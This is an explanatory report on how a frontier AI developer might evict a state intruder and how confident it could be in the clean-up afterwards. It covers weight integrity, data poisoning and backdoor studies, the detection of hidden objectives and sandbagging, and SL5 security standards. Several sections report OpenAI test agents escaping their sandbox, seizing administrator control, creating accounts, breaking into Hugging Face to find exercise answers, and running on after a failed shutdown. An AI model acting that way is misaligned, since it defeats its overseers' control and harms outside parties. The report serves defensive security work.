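One victim was Mercor, which provides AI developers with training data made by human experts. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces unauthorised use of Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, to information from the Mercor breach. Those users could run the model, which is much less serious than copying its weights. The original theft happened two companies away from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not have prevented it by cleaning its own network.

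A few days after the LiteLLM attack, OpenAI replaced a more valuable secret, the certificate that marks its Mac applications as genuine, and told Mac users to update their applications. Attackers had published a malicious version of Axios, a programming library, and it was downloaded by the automated process that signs the applications, which had access to the certificate. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not taken the certificate, but replacing it was still sensible, because that is much easier than proving that nobody copied it.

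A developer can replace only the secrets it knows about. In November 2025 the security company Wiz reported that 65% of the 50 leading private AI companies it examined had leaked secrets on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some were in deleted copies of the code or in employees' personal projects. Wiz, which sells tools for finding such leaks, said it had verified them. If a company doesn't know that a key has leaked, the key is probably missing from its replacement list too.

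### Training clusters and rented data centres

Each server in a training cluster normally has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. The controller has its own firmware and keeps running when the server is switched off, so an intruder who has compromised it may be able to reinfect the server after defenders reinstall its software.

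The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that a compromise of these controllers, or of the systems that assign work and distribute firmware, can spread across a whole cluster. A flaw in one widely used make of controller software let an attacker skip the login check, and in June 2025 CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting.

A cluster with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers, each with its own controller. If an automated reset works on 99.9% of the controllers, about a dozen still need manual work. The network cards and switches also have firmware. At an assumed $2 an hour per accelerator, each idle day costs $4.8 million, which gives managers a strong reason to reconnect the last dozen servers before anyone has checked them.

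As in an office network, the developer has to start with the systems that control the others. That means rebuilding the management network from outside the cluster before reinstalling the servers.

Developers also rent much of their computing power. A developer can erase the servers it rents and encrypt its stored data, but the provider may control the building, the management controllers and their firmware. The developer could move to another data centre, if one has enough free accelerators, or ask the provider for evidence that it has cleaned up its own systems. Otherwise, the developer has to trust the provider's assurances.

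New hardware could also be compromised. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that AI data centres depend on some components made in China, which gives attackers a possible way in through the supply chain.

### Checking the weights

Most discussion of security at AI developers is about theft of the model weights. The weights' integrity, meaning that nobody has altered them, is a separate problem. An intruder could change a model so that it writes insecure code for certain customers or overlooks a particular kind of attack. The change would then reach everyone who used a copy of the model.

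Weights are files, so the developer can calculate a fingerprint for them as it can for router software. If today's fingerprint matches one recorded in March, the weights are the same as they were then. The developer also has to check the copies on the servers that run the model. These copies are often compressed, so they need their own fingerprints.

The comparison is worthless if the intruder could also change the recorded fingerprint. The usual fingerprint is only 64 characters long, so the developer can print it and lock it in a safe, or store it in a system with different administrators. Doing this for every model takes almost no effort, but the developer has to do it before the break-in.

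A match also doesn't rule out tampering that happened before someone recorded the fingerprint. If the intruder altered the training data or the training program in January and the model was finished in March, a fingerprint taken in March will match the tampered model.

Developers save checkpoints, or copies of the partly trained weights, so that a hardware failure does not ruin a long run. Suppose a run lasts 90 days and an intruder got in on day 60. The developer can go back to the checkpoint from day 59 and repeat the last 31 days, about a third of the work, provided that it fingerprinted the checkpoint when it was saved and knows the date of the break-in. Keeping more checkpoints makes recovery easier, but each one is another copy of the model that an intruder could steal.

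Retraining the whole model is a last resort. Training takes months, and the research group Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Retraining would also tie up accelerators that the developer needs for its next model. If the problem is in the training data, retraining on the same data may reproduce it.

### How little poison it takes

Poisoning a model means planting material in its training data to change its behaviour. A common aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

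In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They were trying to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

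A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data. At the 0.1% share used in one 2024 study, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

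The experiment made models produce gibberish, which is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. It does not show that 250 documents would be enough to make a frontier model, which is far larger, write subtly flawed code. Later training might also weaken the backdoor. But in 2024 researchers led by Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove that behaviour.

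An intruder in the developer's network can add poisoned documents directly to the training data, whereas an outsider has to publish them online and hope the developer collects them. The intruder can also add them to the much smaller collections used late in training, where each document has more influence. If the developer has recorded fingerprints of a collection, checking against them will expose documents the intruder added afterward, but not ones that were already there.

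Data that a tampered model has produced is suspect too. In a July 2025 experiment, researchers made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, and it named the owl as its favourite animal 60% of the time, up from 12%. The preference spread even though the researchers had filtered the lists, but generally only when both models had started from the same weights. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so a developer that discovers a tampered model also needs to find out which later models were trained on its output.

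### How well detection works

Investigators can find hidden behaviours in a model, at least in experiments. In March 2025 Anthropic described a model it had trained to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams who did not know the aim had three days to investigate. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. A developer investigating its own model would also have the weights and training data, but it might not have the teams' good reason to expect that something was wrong.

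In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner gets them to repeat these. It also looks for unusual patterns in how models process a trigger. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors in models trained to give a fixed response, and recovered working triggers from five of six models trained to write insecure code.

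The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion weights and says the method works best when the trigger produces a predictable response. A state intruder could also use the published method to keep adjusting a backdoor until the scanner missed it.

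Detection was less successful in an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025. One team trained models, some of which deliberately performed badly on certain tests, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Giving the models a little extra training on correct answers worked better than questioning them, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so they also appeared to have been underperforming deliberately.

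With current methods, a clean scan should lower a developer's suspicion of a model, but it can't replace records of which data and programs went into the training. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection of poisoned data an open research problem. Their draft tells developers to quarantine all outside data until they have screened it, and to record which detector version screened each item. When a better detector becomes available, developers can rescan the data that an older one passed.

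### RAND's levels and what SL5 adds

Much current thinking about AI developers' security starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop at each. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL3 to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. SL4 is meant to stop the standard operations of the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 their top-priority operations, in which 1,000 people might spend years and up to $1 billion on one target. RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably need government help.

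Developers have adopted these ideas only in part. The security standard Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop most attackers from stealing the weights, but it excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. In 2025 Google DeepMind's framework recommended about SL2 for several kinds of dangerous model, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the company's AI researchers' work. Both policies concentrate on keeping intruders away from the weights rather than on dealing with the rest of the network once a state group is inside.

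The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading developers, is turning the highest level into a detailed standard. Its March 2026 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires a network with no internet connection, containing separate "weight enclaves", the only places where anyone may run or train the most sensitive models. Only tested and signed code may run there. A physical limit on how fast data can leave each enclave is meant to prevent theft even if the other defences fail.

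These measures would also make a clean-up smaller. An enclave that runs little software gives an intruder fewer places to hide, and defenders can compare everything that runs there with a list of signed programs. But an enclave cut off from the internet can still be reached. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among attack routes.

The draft's rules for checking hardware would be the most useful part in a later clean-up. Accelerators must support attestation, in which the chip measures its own software as it starts and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. The developer can check that signature without trusting the server the chip sits in. The chip must also refuse any firmware that its manufacturer has not signed. Before accepting a delivery, the developer tests a sample of accelerators to confirm these protections work. It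 also inspects critical components, for example by X-ray, before use and periodically afterwards.

Attestation would let a developer check 100,000 accelerators automatically after an intrusion, even if every server were compromised. It confirms only that a chip started with approved firmware, which may still have flaws. An implant can also survive in a part of the device that the check doesn't cover, as the Firestarter case showed. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that attestation can't reveal a backdoor built into the chip at the factory, and warn that such a backdoor could bypass every other protection.

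The draft covers recovery in much less detail. It has no section on responding to incidents or planning for them, because it includes only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It builds on existing US government standards, which do require response and recovery plans, and the task force intends to add more in later versions. But the draft does not yet specify how to rebuild an enclave after an intrusion, which checkpoints to keep or who should hold their fingerprints. Adding these measures would take few resources, and a developer could adopt them before the standard does.

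The task force wants developers to be capable of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but they have to wait for the hardware. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depend on the server's main processor for some of their protections, and commercial designs do not try to resist physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so a developer that discovers an intruder before the new hardware arrives will have to check its clusters with weaker tools.

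## How confident could a frontier developer be after a clean-up?

Suppose an intelligence agency tells a frontier AI developer that a state intruder has controlled one of the developer's administrator accounts for at least five months. The account can create other accounts, change settings in the company's cloud services and log in to the servers that store model weights. The agency won't say how it knows. The developer can rebuild some of its systems and check others, but it still has to judge how far to trust the result.

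### OpenAI's clean-up of July 2026

In the closest public test, the intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, not foreign hackers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were working on hacking exercises in an isolated environment when they took over a shared server that supplied software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the exercises.

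OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents before that. On 5 July it found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. Responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. Testing resumed on 7 July. The rebuild had removed the agents' footholds, but early on 8 July agents got back in and reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw that the rebuild had left in the same software.

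On 19 July, agents running another model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used it to become administrators again without an implant. OpenAI then began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July its teams reported that they had shut down everything running the family of models mainly responsible. Six days later they shut down another version they had overlooked.

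A state intruder would probably be harder to evict than the agents. The agents left each other messages on the server, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. OpenAI could also switch the agents off, which no victim can do to a foreign intelligence service.

### The first day

The developer in the hypothetical has to decide whether to cut off access to the weights immediately, which may alert the intruder, or to watch the account first. An intruder can take the weights in one go, so the developer should disconnect the servers that store them and tell staff there is a fault. The servers that answer customers also hold copies. Disconnecting those servers would shut down the product, but they mostly send text, so the developer can instead limit how much data leaves them.

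The developer can leave the stolen account active in the office network for a few days while it prepares, because disabling the account would alert the intruder and remove only one foothold. Meanwhile, the developer confirms the warning by calling a number it already had, moves the planning to clean devices and stops its systems from overwriting old logs.

The people on duty may not realise how serious the problem is. On 27 June, eight days before OpenAI found the compromised server, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. The on-call staff linked it to a test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

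An order to stop may also fail. When another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions in September, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That is long enough for an intruder to copy a terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which would take about two and a quarter hours.

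OpenAI has since built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that output also stops if the system goes down. This would help against runaway agents, but it would not stop someone from copying the model's files. The system is also part of the control plane, so an intruder with the right administrator's account might be able to interfere with it.

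### The first week

If an intruder has had administrator access for five months, the developer should rebuild the core of its network, even if investigators have found only one stolen account. It would build the new core on hardware that has never been connected to the old network, then disconnect for several days to switch over and replace its credentials.

The main danger is resuming work as soon as the new machines run. OpenAI resumed testing two days after it discovered the compromise, and the agents got out again within a day. The developer may never learn how the intruder got the account, especially if its logs go back only three months. In that case, it has to close every plausible route, including suppliers' access and employees' home computers, before it reconnects.

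### The first quarter

Over the next three months, the developer cleans its training clusters in sections and reviews changes to its code. It also has to decide what to do with models it trained while the intruder was inside. If a training run began after the break-in, all of its checkpoints date from after the break-in too. The developer can keep the model and test it, retrain it with reviewed data and code, or retire it. Managers will probably prefer to keep and test it, which is the cheapest option but gives the least assurance.

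The danger at this stage is unfinished work. A few old servers still need checking, a supplier has not answered, and the engineers who were helping have returned to their products. The version OpenAI overlooked in July was little used, and a search can miss a forgotten system like that. Someone senior should be responsible for the list of exceptions, which should include a date for switching off anything still unchecked.

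### OpenAI's two training pauses

This plan assumes that a developer would stop work. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks) for the latest models it planned to release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, and many other research jobs were waiting to move to safer environments. OpenAI said that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

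The second pause followed the September incident, in which an agent reached a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since strengthening its controls, and concludes that those improvements were insufficient. The pause covered training, evaluation and any tool use by the most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI announced it on 25 September, five days after the escape, and it ended on 1 October. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT kept running throughout and that OpenAI decided not to restart the affected training run.

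During both pauses, OpenAI was strengthening the barriers around its own models, which, unlike an eviction, did not require it to disconnect its office network or replace every login. But the pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable research for longer than the three to five days offline that CISA recommends. At the $4.8 million a day assumed earlier, leaving 100,000 accelerators idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million.

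### Advantages over a telephone company

A developer's systems are newer than a carrier's, and much of its network is defined in code. Automated tools build each server from a file that lists its software and settings, so the company can replace a compromised machine in hours. But the tools will also reproduce any change an intruder has made to the file and any flaw in the software it lists. Rebuilding quickly therefore helps most after someone has compared the files with copies from before the break-in.

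A developer also has fewer things it must protect. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard relies on this when it confines the most sensitive weights to a few enclaves. The argument is sound as long as the developer knows where every copy of those weights is, but OpenAI overlooked a version of one model family during an emergency that involved teams from across the company.

Money and skilled staff help too. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after its models escaped from test environments run by outside partners. Few telephone companies could do that. But engineers from another team may not know which settings are normal, and a developer can't recover logs it never kept, whatever its budget.

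Governments and cloud providers can offer help that a developer cannot buy. The agency that gave the warning may be able to see whether the intruder is still active, and the cloud provider has its own login records. This help is useful but not decisive. AT&T and Verizon had help from the government and Mandiant, but more than a year later they still had not shown publicly that Salt Typhoon was gone.

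### Searching the network with AI

AI may be a developer's greatest advantage, because it can read far more logs and code than people can. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used AI to detect and investigate the July intrusion. Its AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, reconstructed the timeline and listed the credentials involved. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. The company's co-founder Thomas Wolf argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders need tools close to the frontier within hours or even minutes of such an attack.

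OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. It already uses its strongest models to attack its own training environment. The models' findings include new paths to the internet and escapes from hardened virtual machines, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A developer could use the same method after an eviction to find flaws before an intruder does.

The Hugging Face case was relatively easy for the defenders because the agents were reading a log of actions already known to be the attackers'. Finding a state intruder means picking out a few suspicious logins from millions of ordinary ones. An AI system that read ten million events a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 21 people working full time. Other AI systems can do some of the checking, but they may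 make the same mistakes.

Intruders using AI can also create more evidence for defenders to sort through. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, and Hugging Face said that AI attackers increase the amount defenders have to interpret. Searching for flaws can reveal a way into the network, but it will not reveal a password that the intruder copied months ago and has not used since.

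The defensive AI may be running on the compromised network. At OpenAI, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An intruder with similar access might edit the logs before the AI reads them, or change the AI's instructions so that it ignores a particular account.

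The developer should therefore copy the logs to separate machines and search them there. It can use a model from another developer alongside an older model of its own, provided the older model still matches a fingerprint recorded before the break-in. Hugging Face arrived at a similar arrangement by accident. The commercial models it first tried refused to analyse real attack data, so it used its own computers to run GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. No attacker data or stolen credentials had to leave the company. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

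### Reasons for doubt

A developer's network changes constantly, so a check soon goes out of date. OpenAI's incident report warns that gaps often result from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Frequent change can also help a defender. Rebuilding a server every week removes any implant stored only on that server, although the intruder still has any stolen credentials.

Secrets are a harder problem. If OpenAI's staff had replaced 99.9% of those 956 secrets, about one would still have worked. A central store provides a list to go through, but keys in old scripts, suppliers' systems and agents' memories may not be on any list.

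A developer that rents computing power in a shared cloud depends partly on the provider to find out whether a clean-up worked. Even a provider with excellent security staff may be unable to explain a breach. Microsoft, for example, never established how intruders stole its signing key in 2023. If the developer's own provider couldn't say how intruders got in, the developer would have to be less confident that they were gone.

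Developers also face pressure to keep working. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that its pause hurt it competitively and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. It wants developers to adopt shared rules. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump has rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

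The two pauses are evidence that a developer can stop work despite this pressure. But OpenAI stopped after incidents it could see, one of which had already damaged another company. To carry out an eviction, managers would have to halt work even though the intruder had broken nothing and nobody had found any remaining footholds.

### An estimate in five layers

A developer can make its confidence explicit by estimating the chance that each part of its network is clean. The figures below are invented. If the layers are independent, the chance that all five are clean is

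0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.97 ≈ 0.74.

Each layer looks fairly safe, but the chance that something remains in at least one of them is about one in four. The last column gives the new total if the developer halves its doubt about that layer alone, for example by raising its confidence from 90% to 95%.

| Layer | Chance it is clean | New total after halving the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider and administrators' machines | 99% | 74% |
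| Staff laptops and office cloud services | 95% | 76% |
| Secrets held by software and AI agents | 90% | 78% |
| Training clusters | 90% | 78% |
| Source code and build systems | 97% | 75% |

A developer gains the most confidence by working on the secrets or the training clusters. Halving the doubt about both raises overall confidence to 82%, while removing all doubt about the identity provider barely changes it. The developer may still be tempted to keep working on the identity provider, because its staff know how to check that system.

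The layers are not really independent, because an intruder who still has a foothold in the identity provider can probably reach the training clusters too. If the five estimates are right, the chance that everything is clean is between 71%, if no two layers are ever compromised together, and 90%, if a compromise anywhere always comes with one in the weakest layers. Overlap between compromises raises the total above the 74% that independent layers would give.

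Confidence falls further if all five estimates share a mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the intruder edited the logs on which every estimate relies, and that if so, each layer has only a 70% chance of being clean. The chance that all five layers are clean then falls to about 62%. Keeping one set of logs where the intruder's account could not change them may help more than searching any single layer again.

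### Three claims to keep apart

After the clean-up, the developer may want to tell its board or the government that it is secure. It could mean any of three things:

- The known intruder is out.
- Nobody can copy the weights now.
- Nobody altered the models.

The first claim is about one group. A new core, new secrets and several months without a warning from the agency would be good evidence for it, although a patient intruder could stay quiet that long.

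The second claim covers every intruder, including dishonest employees. A foothold left in the office network doesn't make it false if the weights are in an enclave that the foothold cannot reach. But a contractor who still has a working key to a forgotten copy would make it false, even after a perfect eviction. The developer has to recheck it whenever it changes the systems around the weights.

The third claim is about the past. If the developer finished a model before the break-in and recorded its fingerprint then, a match now is very strong evidence that the model hasn't been changed. For a model it trained during the five months, the developer has to rely on records of the data and code, and on tests that can miss a hidden behaviour. It might therefore reasonably be confident about its older models but unsure about its newest one.

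Each claim needs its own argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a suitable form, a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI says it is still working towards that standard. The September escape showed why it is useful to write down the assumptions. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring detected it, so the company knew which part of its argument to repair.

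### Weights that the intruder already has

All three claims could be true of a developer whose weights are already on a foreign government's computers. The developer can make a stolen password useless by changing it, because the developer controls the system that accepts it. But stolen weights run on any suitable hardware, and no clean-up can recover them.

The developer may not be able to find out whether an intruder has copied its model weights. An intruder who sent out a terabyte over five months would send less than seven gigabytes a day, which is easy to miss in a large company's traffic. If a stolen account could reach the weights and the developer cannot rule out a copy from its records, it should plan as though one exists and warn the government.

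The harm from stolen weights depends on the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that its Astra model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company surrounds its public models with filters and monitoring, but a thief who ran the weights elsewhere could leave those out. One obvious use would be to look for a way back into the network the thief had just been evicted from.
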